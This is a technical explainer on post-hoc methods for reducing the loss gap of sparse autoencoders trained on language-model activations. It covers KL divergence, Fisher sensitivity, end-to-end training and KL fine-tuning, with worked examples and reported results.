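# Post-hoc methods for reducing the loss gap of trained sparse autoencoders

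## The loss gap left by a dictionary trained on reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide neural network with a single hidden layer that researchers use to study the internals of a language model. It takes a vector that the model computes partway through processing a text and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as a topic or a grammatical role. The approximation loses information, so the model predicts the next word less well when the approximation replaces the original vector. The loss gap is the size of this decline. Post-hoc methods start from an SAE already trained in the ordinary way and try to shrink the gap without training a new SAE from scratch.

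### Activations and dictionaries

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both read the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the value of an internal vector, such as the residual stream, at one place in the network for one token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that researchers have used to test several repair methods, a residual stream activation has 2,304 entries.

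SAEs rest on the hypothesis that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions, drawn from a stock far larger than the number of entries in the vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, write the encoder and decoder as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

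Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $f$ is a vector with many more entries than $x$, nearly all of them zero. Each entry of $f$ is a latent. A latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines which activations switch it on, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is added to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "feature" for the concept that a latent is supposed to represent. This distinction is useful because training doesn't guarantee that the two match. L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

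The function $\sigma$ makes the code sparse and can take several forms. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This alone leaves too many latents active, so training adds an L1 penalty on the sum of the latents' values, which also shrinks the values that survive. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) applied it to language models at large scale. JumpReLU zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each latent and leaves larger values unchanged. Its training penalises the number of active latents directly.

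The activation function matters when a post-hoc method changes a dictionary's weights or input. A TopK dictionary still uses at most $k$ latents per token. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active latents can change, so a method can reduce the loss gap just by letting more latents fire.

Ordinary SAE training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ (usually averaged, hence MSE, mean squared error), plus a sparsity penalty where the activation function needs one. This objective needs only activations, so a lab can run the language model once, store and shuffle the activations, and train many SAEs on them. Lieberum and colleagues put the storage needed at about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens at a single site in Gemma 2 9B. However, the layers after the SAE play no part in training. Squared error weights errors in all directions equally, but later layers may be very sensitive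 to errors in some directions and barely affected by errors in others.

### Splicing and the loss gap

Splicing tests how much the errors matter. Researchers run the model on held-out text as far as the SAE's layer, replace each activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. For one token, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss gap as

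$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{BASE}},$$

the loss with the SAE spliced in minus the loss of the original model. Other papers call the same quantity delta loss, delta cross-entropy or splice cost.

Take an invented case. A model has a loss of 2.50 nats on some text, and 2.62 with an SAE spliced in. The gap is 0.12 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 11% on (geometric) average. Someone then applies a repair, and the spliced loss comes down to 2.56. The share of the gap closed is

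$$\frac{2.62-2.56}{2.62-2.50} = \frac{0.06}{0.12} = 50\%.$$

The baseline stays at 2.50, the loss of the original model, even if the repair has altered the model's own weights.

Percentages like this are hard to interpret without the starting gap. A method that closes 30% of a 0.24-nat gap removes 0.072 nats, more than the repair above, but leaves the loss 0.168 nats above the original model's, compared with 0.06 for that repair. The gap also depends on the text. Lieberum and colleagues found their smallest gaps on formulaic mathematics problems and their largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection, so gaps measured on different data are not strictly comparable.

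### How the gap relates to KL divergence

The loss gap asks how well the spliced model predicts real text. One could ask instead how far its predictions have moved from those of the original model, and the usual measure for that is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution over the next token and $q$ the spliced model's. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\bigl[\log p(t) - \log q(t)\bigr].$$

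The bracket is exactly what the loss gap averages, because a token $t$ costs the original model $-\log p(t)$ and the spliced model $-\log q(t)$. Only the weights differ. KL weights each possible token by the probability $p$ that the original model gives it, whereas the loss gap takes the token that the text happens to contain. The two agree on average if the text follows the model's own distribution, as it would if the model had written it. Real text follows some other distribution $r$, and a line of algebra gives

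$$\text{loss gap} = \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q) - \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p).$$

The loss gap is the spliced model's loss on real text minus the original model's, so it is negative whenever the spliced model predicts the text better. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictions are identical.

For example, suppose only three next tokens are possible. The original model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The KL divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.4) + 0$, or about 0.023 nats. The loss gap is +0.18 if the first token comes next and −0.29 if the second does, so in the second case splicing improves the prediction. Over many such contexts, if the tokens occur in the original model's 60/30/10 proportions, the average gap is 0.023, the same as the KL. If they occur in 50/40/10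 proportions, the average gap is −0.024, but the KL is unchanged.

In practice, the loss gap and the KL divergence are often close. For example, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many SAEs, lists measurements for one on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. This SAE reads the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 and has 16,384 latents, of which about 80 are active per token. The model's loss is 2.94 nats without the SAE and 3.05 with it, a gap of 0.11, and the KL divergence is 0.10.

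The loss gap and KL can also disagree badly. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an average gap of −0.20 for the SAE of that name with 64 active latents, against +0.10 for a plain TopK SAE in the same comparison. The model therefore predicts that test text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. This may be useful for other purposes, but a spliced model whose loss is 0.20 lower than the original's is making noticeably different predictions, so it is not faithful to the original. A negative gap also makes the share of the gap closed misleading, because the share would rise past 100% as a repaired model's loss fell further below the original's. Anyone who wants the spliced model to behave like the original has good reason to check KL as well as the gap.

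Papers write the two arguments of KL in different orders. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which introduced training SAEs on KL divergence from the start, puts the spliced model's distribution first, as do Chen and colleagues. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) puts the original model's first. The written order does not determine which direction the code computes, since PyTorch's KL function takes the approximating distribution before the reference one. The choice makes little difference when the distributions are close. In the three-token example, the two directions give 0.023 and 0.024.

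### How large the gap is

For some years, researchers usually scored SAEs by the fraction of loss recovered, which compares the loss gap with the increase in loss from replacing the activation with zeros. Zeroing the residual stream breaks the model, so almost any SAE looks excellent by comparison. With the Neuronpedia SAE, zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12.44 nats, so a gap of 0.11 nats gives a score of 0.99.

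Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative measure, the amount of pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced one. They had trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but splicing it in gave GPT-4 the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both figures can hold because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. The measure covers only total loss, so the spliced GPT-4 did not necessarily have the same abilities as a smaller model. It also requires a family of comparable models trained at different compute levels, which few groups have, and later papers mostly give the gap in nats. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured gaps from 0.080 to 0.238 nats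 for TopK SAEs with $k=64$ in the middle layers of nine open models.

Lieberum and colleagues found consistently larger loss gaps for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP sublayer, although both left about the same fraction of variance unexplained. They conjecture that this is because all information from earlier layers reaches later ones through the residual stream, while any one sublayer adds only a small part of it. A large relative error in one sublayer's output would then still be a small error in the stream as a whole.

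Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to the loss gap, at least across different settings. The Neuronpedia SAE explains 75% of the variance in its activations and raises the loss by 0.11 nats. An SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% and raises it by 0.115. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the main reason for the mismatch is fairly clear. A single direction carries 99.9% of the variance in that Qwen model, so an SAE can explain almost all the variance by reconstructing that direction well, even if it misses a third of the variance in the other directions.

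Within one family of SAEs the relation is much more regular. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, the gap and the KL divergence both follow a power law in MSE as the dictionary gets wider. Their fits also suggest that widening the dictionary can reduce the error only so far. With $k$ fixed, the best-fitting formula for GPT-4 includes an error term that no number of latents removes. At $k=128$ this term is about 18% of the error from always guessing the average activation. Allowing more active latents lowers it but makes every activation harder to read. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal nothing, so reconstruction isn't the goal in itself. The useful question is how far the gap can shrink at a fixed width and L0.

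### Where a repair can act

One way to reduce the gap is to train the dictionary a little more. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) adds a short final phase that trains the SAE on KL divergence as well as reconstruction error. The KL term lets the language model's later layers influence what the SAE learns, which reconstruction error alone does not. The language model is unchanged, though the SAE's latents may shift.

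Chen and colleagues leave the dictionary frozen and adjust the model around it, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$W_0x \;\longrightarrow\; W_0x + ABx.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, $A$ is $d$ by $r$ and $B$ is $r$ by $m$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either dimension. For example, a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix, whose dimensions match the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, has 5,308,416 entries. A rank-64 adapter for it has $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 64 = 294{,}912$ entries, or 5.6% as many, and a rank-16 adapter has 1.4% as many. Usually one of the two thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapted model initially matches the original.

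The remaining option is to correct the reconstruction with a small map placed between the SAE and the rest of the model. Karvonen tried a linear map, $y = \hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are thin matrices as in LoRA, and a version that replaces $UV$ with a small nonlinear network. Neither changes the SAE or the language model. The linear map is equivalent to a restricted way of retraining the decoder. Since $\hat{x}$ is the decoder bias plus a weighted sum of decoder directions, multiplying it by $I+UV$ gives the same result as multiplying the bias and every direction by $I+UV$. A single low-rank transformation therefore moves all the directions together, and the latents that fire on a given activation stay the same.

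## Training against the model's output: the origin of the KL objective

All of these repairs use KL divergence as a training objective. Braun and colleagues introduced it for SAEs to find the features that matter most to the model's output.

### Why equal errors do unequal harm

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the SAE's error on one activation, and treat the KL divergence at the model's output as a function of $e$. It is zero when $e$ is zero and can never be negative, so its slope at $e=0$ must be zero too. For a small error the first term that counts is therefore quadratic:

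$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e.$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the output distribution with respect to the activation. The formula is the same for either order of KL's two arguments.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, writes the matrix as $F = J^\top H J$. $J$ holds the derivatives of the model's final vector with respect to the activation, so $Je$ is approximately the change that the error $e$ causes in the final vector. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's own vector. $H$ is the covariance of these token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to the tokens. An error that raises the scores of all the plausible tokens equally is not penalised, because only differences between scores affect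 the probabilities.

Suppose an activation has just two entries and

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An error of length 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.05$ nats. An error of the same length along the second axis gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0005$ nats, a hundred times less. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so MSE training penalizes them equally. Under KL training, an error along the second axis would have to be ten times as long as the one along the first to receive the same penalty.

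Sensitivity is far more uneven in real models than this. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, Wang and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of $F$ was typically about 70 million times the smallest. The median effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the sensitivity, was 29 out of 768. $F$ also changes from one context to the next, so no fixed reweighting of the squared error would replace KL.

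Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, describe a bias in SAEs trained only on activations, which tend to neglect features with small activation values even if those features strongly influence the output. They leave the loss unchanged and use gradients to help choose which $k$ latents a TopK SAE keeps.

The quadratic formula is accurate when the error is small enough. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) made small changes to the activations of 11 models and compared the measured KL with the prediction. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also switched off active SAE latents one at a time in a Pythia model. The predicted KL ranked these 303 interventions almost exactly as the true KL did (a rank correlation of 0.997,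 against 0.896 for the size of the latent's activation).

A whole SAE error is usually much bigger than that. The Gemma SAE that explains 75% of the variance has a root-mean-square error about half the activations' root-mean-square distance from their mean. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) scaled SAE errors to many lengths and measured the KL at each. The curves were flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line, whereas a quadratic would keep getting steeper. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes a pattern that fits this, in which moving an activation within one region barely changes the output but crossing into another can change it a lot. Some of the shape may come from KL itself, since *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found a similar step even for changes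 made at the model's last layer.

So $F$ explains why direction matters, but we shouldn't expect it to give the loss gap of a real SAE in nats. Direction still matters for errors of realistic size. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed an earlier finding that an SAE's reconstruction error changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a random error of the same length does. At layer 6, the difference largely disappeared when they drew the random errors from the directions in which activations vary. SAE errors seem to be ordinary errors in directions the model uses, while uniformly random errors mostly fall in directions it doesn't use.

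### Three losses

Training on the KL divergence directly avoids the approximation. The SAE's output goes through the real later layers, and the gradient that comes back reflects whatever those layers do with an error of that size. Braun and colleagues compared three losses, all with a ReLU dictionary and an L1 penalty on the latents $f$. The first is ordinary training, which they call local:

$$L_{\text{local}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \phi\,\|f\|_1.$$

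The second, end-to-end training, drops reconstruction entirely. With $p$ and $q$ as before,

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \phi\,\|f\|_1.$$

The third adds a penalty on how far the spliced model's activations drift from the original's in the layers after the SAE:

$$L_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \phi\,\|f\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\bigl\|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\bigr\|^2.$$

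Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $x^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the spliced model's activation at the same layer. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the loss has no term for reconstructing the SAE's input. The language model stays frozen in all three cases. Braun and colleagues contrast this with codebook features, an earlier method that trained the model's weights together with the dictionary.

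The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero). Each dictionary had 46,080 latents, 60 times the width of the stream, and was trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens of web text. Varying the sparsity coefficient $\phi$ gave SAEs with a range of L0 values. A much smaller model trained on children's stories gave similar results.

### What the output objective gained

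At layer 6, the local SAE had a loss gap of 0.145 nats with 69.4 active latents per token. The end-to-end SAE had a gap of 0.144 nats with 27.5 active latents, and the SAE with the downstream term had a gap of 0.125 nats with 36.8. About 26,000 latents ever fired in the local SAE, compared with 22,000 in the end-to-end SAE and 15,000 in the SAE with the downstream term.

Braun and colleagues also compared the losses at equal L0 by interpolating between their layer 6 runs. At L0 values from 50 to 300, SAEs trained with either new loss had less than 45% of the local SAE's gap. Training with the ordinary objective had therefore not found an available SAE of the same size and sparsity with a much smaller gap. Giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data made no noticeable difference.

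The advantage depends on the layer. These are the runs that Braun and colleagues matched for L0 at each one, with the loss gap in nats and L0 in brackets:

| SAE placed before | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end + downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| Layer 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| Layer 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

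At layer 10, the end-to-end SAE's loss gap is still about 65% of the local SAE's. The two are only loosely matched on L0, and the mismatch favours the local SAE, so the end-to-end SAE's true advantage is probably somewhat larger, though it still looks smaller than at layer 2. All the local SAEs here use ReLU with an L1 penalty, which later SAE designs have largely replaced, so the 45% figure may not carry over to a TopK or JumpReLU dictionary.

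Layer 10 provides an example of how a local SAE can waste capacity. Braun and colleagues plotted the latents of the local and downstream SAEs together and found a region with 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the downstream SAE. The region's latents had no obvious shared meaning, but they all pointed away from the first principal component, the direction in which the model's activations vary most. To test whether this direction mattered, the researchers replaced each activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text, at every position except the first. This changed the model's predictions by only 0.01 nats of KL, less than the same test did for any other of the top 30 principal components. MSE rewards an SAE for reconstructing such a direction closely because its variance is large. The downstream SAE reconstructed it well at the first position, where activations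 are extreme outliers, and poorly everywhere else.

### Alternative pathways

The KL objective depends only on the model's final predictions, so an SAE could satisfy it by writing something into the residual stream that leads the later layers to the same predictions by a different route. Braun and colleagues give the example of a latent that exploits a transformation in a later layer which the original model never uses, or uses for another purpose. Such an alternative pathway is a serious problem for interpretability, because a researcher who traced the latent forward would find a real mechanism in the spliced model and wrongly conclude that the original model worked that way.

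The Fisher picture suggests that if a few dozen directions account for most of the output's sensitivity in a given context, the KL term barely constrains the SAE in the other directions.

Two findings suggest that the end-to-end SAE used this freedom. First, although its loss gap was nearly the same as the local SAE's, its spliced model had much larger errors at every layer after the SAE. Part of the difference was scale. At layer 6, after the first position, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average only 31% as long as the original activations, against 92% for the local SAE. GPT-2 normalises the length of the residual stream before each sublayer, so the model can tolerate a shorter vector. But each later sublayer then adds its output to a stream about a third of the usual length, which changes the balance between old and new information. Rescaling the activations before comparing them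 brought the end-to-end SAE much closer to the original but did not change the ordering of the three SAEs.

Second, the end-to-end SAE learned quite different latents when Braun and colleagues retrained it from another random seed, while local SAEs learned similar ones. Many different dictionaries can evidently produce the same predictions, so it is hard to treat any one of them as the set of features the model uses. A reader commenting on Apollo Research's summary checked whether the latents still fired on the same tokens even if their decoder directions differed. The overlap between seeds was much lower for the end-to-end SAEs than for the others.

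The downstream term reduces both problems. In the later layers, the downstream SAE's activation errors were almost the same as the local SAE's. Its latents were about as consistent across seeds as the local SAE's, and closer to them than the KL-only SAE's latents were, though one group still had no close match among the local SAE's latents. The term did little harm to loss or sparsity. At layer 2, the downstream SAE's loss gap was slightly smaller than the KL-only SAE's, possibly because the extra terms make training more stable. The downstream SAE was still worse than the local SAE at reconstructing the layer 6 activation, which its loss did not train it to do.

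Local SAEs are not very reproducible across seeds either. Researchers at EleutherAI trained two TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights, and found that only about 53% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs whose reconstruction error settled within tens of training epochs, while the agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. Braun and colleagues matched each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and let several latents share the same neighbour, which makes two dictionaries look more alike than a one-to-one matching would. The gap between end-to-end and local SAEs is still large on their measure, but "robust across seeds" is too strong a description of the local ones.

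### The Goodhart objection

Before this work, researchers used the loss gap to evaluate SAEs trained on other objectives. Training on KL means optimising for what had been a test, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They answer that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and so should optimise directly for the best available measures of it, including KL, the loss gap and downstream reconstruction error.

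This answers one version of the objection well. A smaller loss gap is useful in itself, and it would be odd to avoid training for it just to keep it as a test. But a small gap is also supposed to be evidence that the SAE has captured the model's own computation, and their KL-only SAE is a counterexample. It explains more performance per active latent than the local SAE, but appears to do so partly through computation that differs from the model's own. Adding the downstream term addresses the symptom, but it also makes downstream error a training target. A low downstream error is therefore weaker evidence that the downstream SAE has captured the model's computation than the same error would be for a local SAE.

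Better tests use quantities that none of the losses contain. Braun and colleagues had one language model write an explanation of each latent and another use it to predict when the latent fires, for about 200 latents per dictionary. At matched L0 they found no difference between local and downstream SAEs. At matched loss the downstream SAE scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. These results are reassuring about whether people can understand the latents, but they don't show that the model uses them.

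Lee and Heimersheim looked at that second question with the layer 6 SAEs that Braun and colleagues had released. They pushed activations along the decoder directions of individual latents and measured how much the predictions changed. The KL-only SAE's directions had the smallest effect of the three types at similar L0, although they should have large effects if end-to-end training finds the features that matter most for the output. The downstream SAE's directions had less effect than the local SAE's for small pushes, and the difference shrank for larger ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end directions are spread more evenly through the space, so fewer of them line up with the directions the model is sensitive to.

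The experiment is limited because it used latents that were not active in the text, and pushing a model towards an absent feature doesn't test what a present one does. The paper also notes that equal L0 may be an unfair basis for comparison, because end-to-end SAEs explain more performance at the same L0. Still, the result goes against the most natural reading of "functionally important".

A low average KL can also hide failures on particular tasks. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides an example, though it tests a different training method. In three GPT-2 comparisons, its SAEs had about 1 to 3% lower output KL on ordinary web text than plain MSE SAEs, but in all three they were worse at preserving the model's preference for the correct name over an incorrect one. An average over general text gives little weight to a behaviour that appears in few contexts, so a method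 that trains on that average will also give it little weight.

### The cost, and a cheaper starting point

End-to-end training is slow because every step runs the rest of the language model forwards and backwards. Storing activations in advance saves computation only for the layers before the SAE. Braun and colleagues report that end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. On one A100 GPU, a layer 6 SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes with the local loss and about 11 hours 20 minutes with either end-to-end loss. The slowdown was largest at layer 2, where most of the model lies after the SAE.

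Braun and colleagues saw a possible way around this in their comparison of latents. The downstream and local SAEs learn fairly similar directions, so a local SAE may be a good starting point for training with the downstream loss, and that compute-heavy phase could then be short. They did not test this, but the reader who had checked the seeds singled it out as a very interesting part of the future work. Karvonen later added a simpler version, a short final phase that took up only the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens.

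## Fine-tuning the dictionary on KL divergence

In March 2025, Karvonen proposed a final training phase whose loss is the KL divergence at the model's output plus the ordinary reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. The reconstruction term replaces the penalty that Braun and colleagues put on errors in later layers. The phase covers only the last 15 to 25 million tokens of training. Typical training runs use 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so 25 million is 0.5% to 10% of the total.

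### One training step

The procedure starts from an SAE that has already trained on reconstruction error alone. The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. Each step goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a small batch of whole passages, and keep the activations $x$ at the SAE's layer and the model's next-token distributions $p$.
2. Pass $x$ through the SAE to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
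3. Run the model on the same passages with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at every position, and keep the new distributions $q$.
4. Compute the reconstruction error, $M$, and the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$, here called $D$.
5. Compute a scale factor $\alpha$ from the two numbers and combine them into one loss.
6. Send the gradient back through the frozen later layers to the SAE, and update the SAE's weights.
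7. Lower the learning rate slightly.

The loss and the scale factor are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac12\,(M + \alpha D), \qquad \alpha = \frac{M}{D + 10^{-8}}.$$

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. The learning rate starts at $5\times10^{-5}$ and decays linearly to zero. Each batch holds one or two passages of 1,024 tokens. With two per batch, 25 million tokens take about 12,000 steps.

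Ordinary SAE training shuffles the activations, but KL fine-tuning needs whole passages in their original order, because the model's prediction at one position depends, through attention, on the reconstructions at all earlier positions. The activations in a fine-tuning batch come from one or two documents, so they are correlated. Lieberum and colleagues had found that shuffling improves SAEs, which is a reason to train mostly on shuffled activations and stop shuffling only at the end. To check whether the correlation hurt fine-tuning, Karvonen raised the batch from 2 passages to 32, and the SAEBench scores barely changed.

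### How the scale factor balances the two losses

Suppose a batch gives a reconstruction error of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Then $\alpha = 2.0/0.01 = 200$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(2.0 + 200\times0.01) = 2.0$, the same as the reconstruction error alone. Without this scaling, the KL divergence would make up about half a percent of the total and have almost no influence on training.

A fixed multiplier could correct this for one SAE, but not for all of them. Karvonen saw reconstruction errors from 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations had been normalised. A multiplier of 50 makes the two terms equal at the lower end of that range but leaves the KL term at 5% of the reconstruction error at the upper end, while a multiplier of 1,000 makes the KL term 20 times the reconstruction error at the lower end. Braun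 and colleagues had to tune the weights in their loss by hand. The per-batch $\alpha$ avoids this tuning and makes the balance independent of the units of the activations, since doubling every activation multiplies both $M$ and $\alpha$ by four.

During backpropagation, $\alpha$ must be treated as a constant, as McDougall and colleagues state for their version of the loss. If the gradient also flowed through $\alpha$, then $\alpha D$ would equal $M$ whatever the KL divergence was, so the loss would reduce to $M$ and this phase would just be more reconstruction training on unshuffled data.

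With $\alpha$ held constant (and the $10^{-8}$ ignored), the gradient with respect to the SAE's weights is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\Bigl(\nabla M + \frac{M}{D}\nabla D\Bigr) = \frac{M}{2}\Bigl(\frac{\nabla M}{M} + \frac{\nabla D}{D}\Bigr) = \frac{M}{2}\,\nabla\log(M D).$$

The ratios $\nabla M/M$ and $\nabla D/D$ measure relative change in the reconstruction error and the KL divergence, so a 1% cut in either lowers the loss by the same amount. In the example, a 1% cut in reconstruction error is 0.02, which lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\times0.02 = 0.01$. A 1% cut in KL is only 0.0001 nats, but it lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\times200\times0.0001$, which is also 0.01. A weight change that cuts KL by 10% and raises reconstruction error by 5% lowers the loss by 0.05, so gradient descent will make it. Training settles where no small change can cut one of the losses by a larger percentage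 than it raises the other.

The incentive to reduce KL doesn't weaken as KL gets smaller. If KL falls to 0.005 nats while the reconstruction error stays at 2.0, $\alpha$ rises to 400, so a further 1% cut in KL counts as much in the loss as before.

Setting $\alpha$ separately for each batch makes the fine-tuning phase minimise something closer to the average logarithm of KL than to average KL, so text on which the SAE does badly gets less weight per nat than a plain average would give it. For example, if two batches have the same reconstruction error but KL divergences of 0.02 and 0.005 nats, a cut of 0.001 nats counts four times as much in the second batch, because it is 5% of the first divergence and 20% of the second. Karvonen considered smoothing $\alpha$ over several batches but preferred to balance each one exactly, so that the ratio between the reconstruction terms and any sparsity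 penalty stays constant. The effect is probably small in practice, since $\alpha$ varied little between batches and the balancing did not worsen the final loss.

### Why a sparsity penalty keeps its weight

The coefficient $\lambda$ of a ReLU dictionary's sparsity penalty is something a researcher has tuned, often with many training runs, to reach a chosen L0. In Karvonen's ReLU SAEs the full loss during ordinary training is

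$$M + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|w_i\|_1,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $w_i$ is its decoder direction. Multiplying by the size of $w_i$ closes a loophole. Without it, an SAE could halve every latent's value and double every decoder direction, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty.

If the penalty term in the example above is 0.5, the ordinary training loss is 2.0 + 0.5, and the penalty is a fifth of it. During fine-tuning, $\alpha$ keeps the rest of the loss at 2.0, so the penalty is still a fifth. A fixed multiplier of 1,000 would raise the rest of the loss to $\tfrac12(2.0 + 10) = 6.0$. The penalty would then be only 8% of the total, and the SAE could reduce its loss by letting many more latents fire.

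The match is exact for any change that reduces both losses by the same percentage. Shrinking the whole error vector slightly is roughly such a change, since for small errors the KL divergence and the squared error both grow with the square of the error's length. Individual latents, however, can reduce the two losses by different percentages. A latent that cuts the reconstruction error by 1% and KL by only 0.2% has a benefit of 1% of $M$ in ordinary training. In fine-tuning its benefit is the average of the two percentages, 0.6% of $M$, which may no longer outweigh the penalty for firing. A latent that cuts the reconstruction error by 1% and KL by 3% has a benefit of 2% of $M$ in fine-tuning, so its firing becomes easier to justify. Fine-tuning therefore changes which latents have enough benefit to outweigh the penalty, and the average number that fire can drift even though the totals match.

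Karvonen saw some drift in L0 and suspected that the unshuffled activations caused it. The change in how useful each latent is could also be a cause. L0 has to be controlled because a loss gap measured at an L0 of 90 isn't comparable with one measured at 80.

The remedy is a small controller, adapted from code by Glen Taggart, that adjusts $\lambda$ at every step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.999\,\lambda & \text{if the current L0 is below the target,}\\ 1.001\,\lambda & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

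The update to $\lambda$ depends only on whether L0 is above or below the target. If L0 stays above the target for 100 steps in a row, $\lambda$ grows by about 10%, and doubling it takes about 700 steps. A run of 15 million tokens with two passages per batch has roughly 7,300 steps, which is enough for a large correction. A single unusual batch changes $\lambda$ by only 0.1%. Eventually $\lambda$ hovers around the value at which L0 is above the target about half the time. Karvonen reports that this was stable across the experiments.

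### How much of the gap the step closes

Karvonen reports that fine-tuning reduced the loss gap by 20 to 50% across experiments, with sizeable gains for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries. A reduction in that range would shrink a gap of 0.11 nats, like that of the Gemma 2 dictionary on Neuronpedia, to between 0.055 and 0.088 nats.

Karvonen compared a short fine-tune with full end-to-end training on the same amount of data, using TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B at $k$ = 20, 40, 80 and 160. Each dictionary was trained for 500 million tokens. One set used the combined loss throughout, while the other used reconstruction error for 475 million tokens and the combined loss for the final 25 million. At $k$ = 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tuned dictionaries matched or beat the end-to-end ones in about half the training time. Fine-tuning also did slightly better than end-to-end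 training for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,000 latents and $k=80$.

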